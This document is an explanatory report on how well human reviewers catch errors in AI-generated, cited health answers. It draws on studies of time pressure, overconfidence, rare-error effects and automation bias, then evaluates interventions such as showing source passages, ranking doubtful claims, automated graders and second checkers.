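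## How time limits and misplaced confidence weaken the check

Reading sources takes time, and most checkers have little of it. Suppose a pharmacist has to check an answer with 15 cited claims, and she needs 90 seconds to open a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Checking every claim would take 22.5 minutes, and in five minutes she can check three. If one claim is wrong and she picks her three at random, she opens the right source one time in five. If she then recognises the error 80% of the time, her catch rate is 16%. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation works for any answer with one wrong claim:

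catch rate = (claims checked / claims in the answer) × chance of recognising the error

Even if she recognised every error in the sources she opened, she would catch only 20% of the wrong claims, because she doesn't have time to open the rest. At her usual skill, she would have to spend 15 minutes checking ten claims to catch more than half. If the answer contained two wrong claims, in the time she has she would have about a 30% chance of catching at least one and less than a 2% chance of catching both.

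She could instead spend 20 seconds on each of the 15 claims. That would be a better use of five minutes if she recognised more than 16% of errors at that speed. She would probably exceed that rate for links to pages on the wrong subject, but might not for sources about the right treatment but a different device or patient group.

Ninety seconds may be too optimistic. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had an explanation and ten passages already on the screen took 2.7 minutes per claim. At that pace the pharmacist would finish checking only one claim in five minutes. The calculation also leaves out errors that she can't find by opening the cited source, such as an omission or an outdated limit that the source repeats.

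### How much time real work allows

The best figures on working time come from patients' online messages to their clinicians. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies between October 2023 and August 2024. The median response time was 331 seconds when they started from the draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch (NYU Tandon, *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*).

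If those 331 seconds cover everything from opening the message to sending the reply, the clinician has about five and a half minutes to read, edit and check. Two minutes of reading would leave enough time to open two sources and spend 90 seconds on each.

The 24-second difference is weak evidence that drafts save time. Clinicians chose when to use a draft and did so in only 19.4% of cases, so they may have picked the easier messages. A faster reply could also mean that the clinician spent less time checking it.

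Drafts also take time to read, even when no one uses them. The software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message. A message that takes 30 seconds to read would take about 71 seconds with its draft.

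A study of 122 physicians in San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, also associated drafts with longer reading time and no change in reply time. Clinicians don't always notice when drafts fail to save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that many clinicians felt drafts had lightened their work, although measured time savings were inconsistent.

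Editing a draft takes time that a clinician could spend checking it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. The researchers had 146,000 conversations from a rural US health system linked to Dartmouth College. They used most of these as training data and tested the drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. A program compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to delete or add.

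The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions that described what clinicians' replies usually cover. About 20% of the text of its drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts contained 43% of what the clinician had written. A clinician who wanted to send that exact reply would have to delete about four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply themselves. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

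These figures don't measure errors. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician reduced editing by only 24%, so much of the mismatch comes from differences between clinicians.

Three small open models without special instructions included a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts and a treatment plan in 82%. Clinicians included an assessment in 34% of their replies and a treatment plan in 19%. The models therefore gave the clinician more medical statements to verify than the clinician would have written. Only 2% of the drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies.

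Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A clinician who spent the available minutes verifying the dietary advice could easily miss that the draft hadn't asked about pregnancy.

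Dartmouth announced this work under the title *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), but the researchers estimated edits and did not time any clinicians. Neither the New York study nor the Dartmouth study measured how long it takes to check a cited answer's sources.

### What time pressure does to judgement

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time seeing estimates from an image-analysis program that was highly accurate on about half the images. In both rounds, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

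Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. They then looked for harmful switches, in which an expert had been right alone but gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the program. They found harmful switches in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. With so few switches, the true rate under time pressure could be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it.

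The errors in those cases seemed to get larger with the countdown. The experts' wrong estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without it and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues report this only descriptively, because each average comes from 19 cases. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 21 points, so the increase could be due to chance.

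There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the program. The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert moved towards the program's estimate:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − program's|)

An expert who first estimated 20%, saw 40% from the program and settled on 30% would have a reliance score of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Moving further towards the program's estimate helps when that estimate is good but causes larger errors when it is bad.

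The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the program was right, so it is not comparable with the rates for the physicians who used CORA. When the program's advice was wrong, it misled the experts more than 7% of the time. However, nobody repeated the task without the program, and some experts might have crossed the 25% threshold on a second attempt anyway.

The experts also made 29 helpful switches, fewer than the 38 harmful ones, yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the program. Whether the program helped therefore depends on whether a laboratory needs an accurate percentage or only needs to know which side of 25% it falls on.

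Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied less. They also point out that the time pressure clinicians feel usually comes from the number of cases waiting, and a countdown may not reproduce that.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested how time affects people's judgement of sources. They gave 393 people seven documents about a water contamination case and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluting company's offer. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which answered from the documents and linked to them. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory and rated how trustworthy each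 one was.

| Access to the chatbot | Trustworthiness rated correctly, 10 and 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 10 and 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 28.5%, 37.7% | 1.96, 2.23 |
| Throughout | 28.3%, 34.0% | 1.85, 2.03 |
| Last third of the time | 35.6%, 39.0% | 1.94, 2.56 |
| None | 35.3%, 44.3% | 2.11, 2.99 |

People rated the sources more accurately overall when they had more time. But with 30 minutes, participants who had the chatbot throughout rated trustworthiness less accurately than those who had no chatbot. The difference is modest, and Zhi and colleagues advise caution about it. The extra 20 minutes also helped people without a chatbot remember almost one more document, but made little difference to those who had it throughout. A hospital that gives its checkers more time may therefore gain little if they spend it using the system instead of reading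 its sources.

Under time pressure, people wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they had it only near the end. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start scored 3.5 to 3.8, compared with 1.9 for those who had it only in the last third. People without it scored 2.8, not significantly different from any other group. The essays did not reveal how poorly their writers had judged the sources.

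Neither experiment tested cited health answers. The pathologists judged images, and Zhi and colleagues planted no errors in the chatbot's replies, so their experiment can't show what share of errors people catch.

### How confidence goes wrong

In the water contamination experiment, participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, even though their performance did. People who check health answers may be just as unaware of how well they are checking.

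Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose the pharmacist approves 100 answers and is 90% confident in each, but only 80 are right. She expects to have let 10 wrong answers through and has let through 20. Her overconfidence is

average confidence − share right = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

If her hospital asks for a second opinion only when a checker is less than 85% sure, nobody will recheck any of the 20 wrong answers.

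A person's confidence helps others find her wrong answers only if she is less confident in them than in her right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Someone who gets 80% of answers right and is 80% confident in every one is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence gives no clue which ones are wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates were also a worse guide to which answers were right than the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers, which participants couldn't see. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

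When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's uncertainty, people's confidence became more accurate on both counts. The overestimation may be smaller in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the study's questions correctly.

Later studies agree only in part. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.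 Participants were generally more accurate when they were more confident, though the link was stronger in one dataset than the other.

None of these experiments focused on health. The closest medical evidence comes from the pathologists, whose average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.30 alone to 3.64 with the program. Some of that rise was justified, because their estimates also improved. But when they were more confident with the program, they tended to rely on it more. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. CORA may also have produced misplaced confidence, since physicians gave up right answers more often when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

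### Seeing an error and objecting to it

A checker who approves a wrong answer may have missed the error, or may have noticed something odd and let it pass. For example, the pharmacist might see that the source gives week 20 and the answer gives week 30, but assume she has misread a complicated page. Signal detection theory distinguishes between a checker's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and their readiness to object.

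The theory assumes that every answer makes the checker more or less suspicious. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The checker objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. If H is the share of wrong answers she objects to and F is the share of right answers she objects to, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0, about 84% at 1 and about 16% at −1. A higher d′ means that she is better at telling wrong answers from right ones. A higher c means that she needs more suspicion before she objects. Two checkers can have the same ability and very different catch rates:

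| | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker who objects readily | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Checker who objects reluctantly | 31% | 7% | 1 | 1 |

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read one explanation from GPT-3.5 rejected 35% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.74 and a c of 0.76. People who read arguments for both sides rejected 56% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.76 and a c of 0.23. Reading both sides apparently made people readier to disagree with GPT-3.5 (lower c) without making them better at telling when it was wrong (similar d′). The d′ and c values are rough calculations from the averages of two groups of 16 people.

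How readily a checker should object depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the best value of c is

c = (1/d′) × ln [ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false objection / cost of a missed error) ]

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, d′ is 1, and a missed error is as harmful as a false objection. The best value of c is 2.94, and a checker who uses it will object to fewer than 1% of the wrong answers. Her verdicts will still be correct about 95% of the time, because almost all the answers she approves are right. If a missed error is 19 times as harmful, the best value of c falls to 0 and she will object to 69% of the wrong answers. A hospital that judges its checkers by the share of correct verdicts therefore encourages them to approve nearly everything.

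### Why rare errors get through

People become more reluctant to report the things they are searching for when those things are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage for targets, and their miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

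Across many tasks reviewed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer has raised the share that people miss from 10% to as much as 30% or 40%. Most of the change comes from a higher c, meaning that people need more evidence before they report a target. There is little change in d′, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. According to a leading theory, people also give up searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead proposes that people stop paying attention when they rarely find anything.

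Wrong claims in health answers can be as rare as cancers in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. If 5% of answers are wrong and each wrong answer has one wrong claim among 15, about 3.3 claims in 1,000 are wrong. A pharmacist who opened the sources for three claims in each answer would come across a wrong one about once in 100 answers.

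The effect may depend on whether people receive feedback. Caruso and colleagues explain that participants in many of these experiments received it after every decision. Repeatedly being told that there was nothing to find may teach people to expect nothing. In a later experiment on spotting abnormal blood cells, both experts and novices became more reluctant to report rare cells when they received feedback, but not significantly so when they didn't. In some tasks that involved sorting items into categories, people even became more willing to report the rare category without feedback.

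Most people who check health answers are not told whether each approval was correct, so the laboratory effect may be weaker in their work. They still get some feedback from the sources. A pharmacist who opens 50 sources and finds that each supports the claim that cites it has good reason to expect the same of the next one. Also, none of these experiments tested reading a cited page, which differs from searching an image.

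Errors that a checker isn't specifically looking for may be the easiest to miss. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects while also looking for anything in a broader category. When the broader targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. A pharmacist watching for wrong doses could miss an outdated week limit, although reading text may differ from searching for objects.

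Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. Rosbach and colleagues, citing the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, write that blind trust often replaces a vigilant search for information. A complacent checker doesn't open the source, while one who is reluctant to reject the answer may open it, see that it conflicts with the answer, and still approve. Opening more sources would therefore help the complacent checker but might do little for the reluctant one.

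Rosbach and colleagues report that most research links automation bias to multitasking. The bias also occurs when people have only one task, and Rosbach and colleagues note that the difficulty of verifying a machine's output may contribute. Cited answers are hard to verify because the evidence for each claim may be on a different page.

### When little time meets misplaced confidence

The opening example assumed that the pharmacist picks her three claims at random. In practice she would probably check the claims she doubts. Suppose she doubts five of the 15 claims, checks those first in no particular order, and moves on to the others only if she has time. Her catch rate then depends on how likely the wrong claim is to be among the five. If she still recognises 80% of the errors in the sources she opens, her catch rates are:

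| Chance that she doubts the wrong claim | 5 minutes (3 claims) | 7.5 minutes (5 claims) | 22.5 minutes (all 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 80% |
| 33%, no better than chance | 16% | 27% | 80% |
| 67% | 32% | 53% | 80% |

If she has time to check every claim, it doesn't matter which ones she doubts. If she has only five minutes and chooses claims at random, she catches 16% of the errors. Misplaced confidence reduces this to 5%, because she spends more of the time on claims that are right. Good judgement about what to doubt raises it to 32%, as much as doubling the time would if she still chose at random. These numbers are also illustrative, and they assume that she recognises unexpected errors as well as expected ones.

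Which row applies probably depends on the error. People's confidence often tracks their accuracy somewhat, so a checker should usually do better than chance at choosing which claims to doubt. But checkers can scrutinize a plausible error less than a correct claim.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw only a model's answers to general knowledge questions, without sources or explanations, agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. When the answer was wrong, they were also more confident and spent less time on the question (0.89 minutes, compared with 1.05). The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, and they don't expect the pattern to hold for questions in general. It may still hold for medical misconceptions. A pharmacist who learned the week-30 limit for ibuprofen and missed the change would have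 no reason to doubt that claim, and would spend her five minutes checking others. A tool that ranks claims for checking could direct her to it, but only if the tool doesn't make the same mistake.

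## Changing the check so that it catches more

How much a check achieves depends on the error rate before it, the catch rate, the false-change rate and the time each claim takes. Most changes to a check improve one of these, and several make another worse. The evidence comes mostly from students, paid online participants and simulated records. Nobody has compared these changes among clinicians checking cited health answers, so the effects may differ in size for them.

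### Showing the supporting passage

Checkers spend much of their time opening pages and searching them. Software can reduce this time by showing the relevant passage beside each claim.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 members of the US public. Each person judged 15 short answers about news articles on wildlife conservation, about 30% of which were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The third had an explanation from GPT-OSS-20B, the open model that had also written the answers and was told to justify each one. The rejection rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates.

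| What participants saw | Time per answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 40% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 86% in all three groups, with no significant difference, so a study that reported only overall accuracy would not have shown how poorly the explanations worked when the answers were wrong.

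Suppose the pharmacist with five minutes and 15 claims worked at these speeds and picked claims at random. She could check six claims with the full article, nine with passages or eleven with explanations. If one of the 15 claims was wrong, her chance of catching it would be about 29% with the full article, 48% with passages and 30% with explanations. Explanations let her check the most claims, but she would accept most of the errors among the claims she checked. Medical sources are harder to read than news articles, so all three rates would probably be lower in her work.

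The passages also made people reject more right answers. In 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, people with passages would reject about 40 wrong answers and 151 right ones, while people with the full article would reject about 37 wrong answers and 87 right ones. Rejecting a right answer does no harm if the checker then opens the full source and changes her mind. Checking all 191 rejected answers against the full source would take about 2.4 hours, less than the 3.6 hours the passages saved. A tool should therefore keep the full document one click away. The passage group in the experiment did not have this option.

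Software should copy the passage from the document, because a model can misquote it. Participants in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues often said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the retrieved passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

Highlighting has less predictable effects. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged a model's answers to maths and reading questions, with at most two minutes for each. Some saw coloured highlights that linked facts in the answer to facts in the question. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised the share of right answers that students recognised from 79% to 84%, but they lowered the share of wrong answers that students caught from 72% to 55%.

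*PageGuide* (2026), which describes a browser extension that marks the evidence on the web page itself, reports a better result. People correctly judged 70% of wrong answers with the marks and 60% without them. For right answers, the figures were 86% and 71%. The marks saved time only on right answers. One possible reason for the difference is that finding the evidence is much of the work on a long web page. The students already had a short question in front of them, so highlights may have saved them little searching and mainly made the answer look carefully grounded.

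No way of displaying a source helps when the source itself is wrong. For example, the old ibuprofen label would appear beside the week-30 claim, with the supporting sentence marked.

### Ranking the doubtful claims

Ranking should raise the catch rate of a checker who can't examine every claim, by putting the doubtful ones first.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that lists the doubtful parts of a long answer in order of priority, gives a possible reason for each doubt and suggests how to check it. Eighteen students each reviewed two answers on general topics, one with the tool and one with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had five checks per answer, which they mostly used to look things up in Wikipedia.

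With U-Lens, participants finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text with no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. Their judgements were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

That accuracy figure covers only the statements students chose to check, so it leaves out the main benefit of ranking, which is that students check more of the real errors. With U-Lens, about 4.9 of the five checks were on real errors, compared with 3.3 without it. If students judged errors and correct statements equally well, they recognised about 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens and 2.0 with the labels.

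The gain would be smaller for most health answers, because Mei and colleagues excluded nearly flawless answers, which left plenty of errors to find. If only one of an answer's 15 claims is wrong, at least four of any five checked will be correct, however good the ranking is. The check can catch the error only if U-Lens ranks the wrong claim in the top five, and the experiment doesn't establish how often it would.

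Ranking can also draw attention away from the unmarked text. Six of the students worried that the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. But 13 said the tool had pointed out details they would normally have assumed were correct.

*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a related idea, which is to rank the evidence for a single claim and show it one sentence at a time until the checker has seen enough. This could reduce the time per claim, but only five people took part in the user study.

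### Withholding claims that fail a support test

Software can also remove a doubtful claim before anyone sees it. This should lower the error rate before the check.

*Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shao, 2026) describes a system that makes this decision one claim at a time. It turns a medical question into a few candidate claims and scores each against the retrieved passages for support, conflict and limiting conditions. It then states each claim, states it with conditions, reports a conflict or leaves the claim out. For the question about ibuprofen, such a system could state the 20-week limit with its exception for medical advice and leave out an unsupported sentence about dosage.

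On 319 test questions, 8.8% of the important claims lacked support when the system stated everything it had retrieved evidence for. With the full procedure, none lacked support, and the system kept 99.7% of the usable claims.

These figures are less reliable than they look because a program produced the labels that defined "supported" and "usable". When Shao had 100 of those labels re-audited against official sources, the audit confirmed 73. In 11 of the other 27, the program had marked a claim as fully supported when the evidence supported it only under certain conditions. A system that makes that mistake would drop the exception for low-dose aspirin. A much simpler rule, with one set of score thresholds for every question, also reduced unsupported claims to zero. Shao didn't test whether the remaining claims were true or whether human checkers did better with them.

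The support test also has to work on ordinary answers, but automatic graders missed many of the errors that clinicians had marked in MedExpert. Withholding sentences that fail the test can also create omissions. If the search fails to find the FDA warning, the system may remove a correct sentence about kidney risk, and the checker will see a shorter answer with no sign that anything is missing.

Telling the checker that something has been removed may not solve this. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with hospital clinicians from nine US states. For one group, the program hid its inaccurate predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often missed problems that were there (false negatives). The program's developers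 also knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas a system in real use has to guess.

Withholding could also weaken the case for the human check. If it lowered the starting error rate from 5% to 2%, the checker in the earlier example would add more errors than she removed.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A checker who writes down her own answer before seeing the system's can't have taken it from the system. This should help her catch more errors, because in the CORA study physicians caught only errors they had avoided in their own first answers. But nobody has shown that answering first helps. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing GPT-4's answer, but didn't measure how many of GPT-4's errors the physicians caught.

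A physician's first answer may be more useful for flagging cases to review than for replacing the system's answer. In 219 of the 736 CORA decisions (30%), either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. If a clinic sent those cases to a more expert colleague, the colleague would have a chance to correct 48 of CORA's 92 wrong answers, whereas the physicians corrected 31 by themselves. The colleague could also stop physicians from keeping wrong answers of their own. In another 44 cases both were wrong, and a disagreement would also flag any in which they had chosen different wrong answers.

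The system shouldn't receive the checker's answer before it gives its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concludes from simulated and real diagnostic exchanges that a clinician's reasoning can change a model's later output for better or worse. If the system's answer shifts towards the checker's, the two will differ less often, so the check will raise fewer alarms.

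A clinician who answers every question from scratch loses much of the time the system was meant to save. She could instead write down only the most important fact, such as "not after week 20", before opening the system's answer. This would take seconds, but it is untested.

### Warnings and risk messages

Warnings take little effort to use because people can read them once and then check many answers. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed warnings work better than the usual one-line disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the disclaimer or a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a poor health answer. Some cards covered general risks of language models and others risks specific to health. Half of the card versions also explained how the models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five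 health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

People who saw cards trusted AI less for health information than the disclaimer group did (an average of 2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13). Health-specific cards lowered trust further, while the explanations of how models work made no significant difference. The cards didn't make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI (3.85, compared with 3.97). Zhou and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find errors, so the cards' effect on the catch rate is unknown.

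A general warning doesn't identify the wrong answers, so if it works at all, it probably makes people readier to object to right and wrong answers alike. If a warning turned the reluctant checker in the signal-detection example into the ready one, she would object to 69% of wrong answers instead of 31%, and to 31% of right answers instead of 7%. In 1,000 answers with 50 errors, she would catch about 19 more errors and object to about 230 more right answers. That may be worthwhile when a missed error is dangerous and objecting only means opening the source, but not if she rewrites every answer she objects to.

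Warnings attached to particular answers could work better, because wrong answers can carry different warnings from right ones. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which first-person expressions of doubt in an AI system's answers lowered users' trust and raised their accuracy.

### Combining different kinds of grader

Automatic graders can help the checker catch a larger share of errors by flagging answers to review, and graders used together can flag errors that each would miss alone. The best recent evidence concerns actions in patient records rather than written answers.

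Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with correct runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system. In these runs, the agents did tasks such as looking up a laboratory result and ordering a drug. She made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, and had six open models judge every run. A separate program applied fixed rules, for example that a certain laboratory check must come before an order.

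| Planted error | Rule-based program | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 0% | 100% |
| All eight kinds of error | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the models caught 97%, because each caught much of what the other missed. Adding more models helped far less. Ghafouri's main score, the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of correct runs flagged, rose only from 0.81 for the best single model to about 0.85 for all six combined, because the models mostly missed the same errors.

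The models also needed the evidence. When given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't distinguish them from the faulty ones. A grader of health answers should likewise receive the retrieved passages.

It is harder to judge how many false alarms the combination would raise. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed the rule-based program, so that program couldn't raise a false alarm on the correct runs. In ordinary work it might raise many. She calculates that even for the best single model, only 25% of warnings would be real if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. At 25%, a checker would see three false warnings for every real one, and might start to dismiss the real ones too.

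For cited health answers, the most useful rules would probably cover problems that are hard for models and readers to detect. For example, a program could check every cited document against a list of documents that regulators have replaced. It would flag the old ibuprofen label even though the label supports the claim, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

### Adding a second checker

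A second checker seems the obvious way to raise the catch rate, but she also makes false changes. Suppose each of two checkers works independently, catches a third of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones, and any change that either makes goes into the final answer. The share of wrong answers that at least one of them puts right is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

and the share of right answers that at least one of them spoils is

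1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 2%

With a starting error rate of 5%, the error rate after two checkers is 0.05 × 4/9 + 0.95 × 0.0199, or about 4.1%, compared with 4.3% after one. The second checker doubles the checking time and removes about two more errors per 1,000 answers. If the starting rate is below about 4.3%, the second checker adds more errors than it removes.

Having a better judge settle the disagreements helps much more. The next table assumes this judge is right nine times out of ten.

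| Arrangement | Cases the judge sees, per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers left (50 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | None | 43 |
| Two checkers, every change stands | None | 41 |
| One checker, judge reviews every change | 26 | 36 |
| Two checkers, judge settles disagreements | 41 | 26 |

The judge helps mostly by blocking false changes, which are as much of a problem here as missed errors. One checker with a judge does better than two checkers without one, and takes far less work. A hospital might have a senior pharmacist approve each substantive change that a junior colleague makes.

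All this assumes that the two checkers miss different errors. Real checkers often share training and habits, and Ghafouri's six models added little as a group because they missed the same things. If the second checker caught only a sixth of the errors the first had missed, instead of a third, two checkers without a judge would leave about 47 wrong answers, more than one checker alone would. An organisation should therefore choose checkers with different knowledge, such as a pharmacist and a midwife for questions about drugs in pregnancy, and keep each from seeing the other's verdict.

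### A procedure for an organisation

An organisation needs to measure its own check before it can choose sensibly among these options. It should first estimate the error rate without checking, by having experts grade a random sample of answers before any checker sees them. If 20 of 400 are wrong, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%.

Next, it should mix seeded errors into routine work. The best errors to use are ones the system has actually made, including outdated sources, omissions and claims that conflict with their citations. Ghafouri's method of pairing each faulty item with its correct original is worth copying, with the two versions going to different checkers, because it distinguishes people who recognise an error from people who object to everything. Checkers should know that some answers are seeded but not which ones, and software must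 stop every seeded answer from reaching patients.

The catch rate measured during a single week of seeding errors could be higher than the rate in later weeks, when errors are rarer. Continuing to seed errors at a low, steady rate avoids this problem, because the catch rate is then measured under the conditions people actually work in.

Experts measure the false-change rate on ordinary answers. They need to grade the original and changed versions of only those answers whose content the checker changed, because an answer she leaves alone can't have become worse.

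Suppose 5% of answers are wrong before checking, and checkers correct 50 of 150 seeded errors but introduce errors into 10 of about 1,000 right answers. The error rate after checking is then 0.05 × 2/3 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 4.3%, an improvement of 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for that improvement runs from about 0.3 points worse to 1.7 points better, so the organisation doesn't yet know whether its check helps. It should repeat the calculation for serious errors alone.

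If the error rate is clearly lower after checking than before, and the improvement justifies the staff time, the organisation should keep the check. If checkers miss errors without opening the cited sources, it should try displaying the source passages or ranking the claims. If they open the sources and still approve the errors, more time is unlikely to help, and a rule-based grader or a second opinion is a better choice. If checkers' mistaken changes cancel the benefit, someone should approve changes before they go out. The organisation should test each modification with a new round of seeded errors, because several of the tools described here saved time but led checkers to catch a smaller share of errors.

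If the check still adds as many errors as it removes, the organisation should drop it and spend the time improving the documents or the search. Dropping the check doesn't make the answers safe to send. If a 5% error rate is too high for questions about drugs in pregnancy, a pharmacist should answer them instead of the system. The organisation should measure the errors again whenever it changes the model, the document collection or the people who check.
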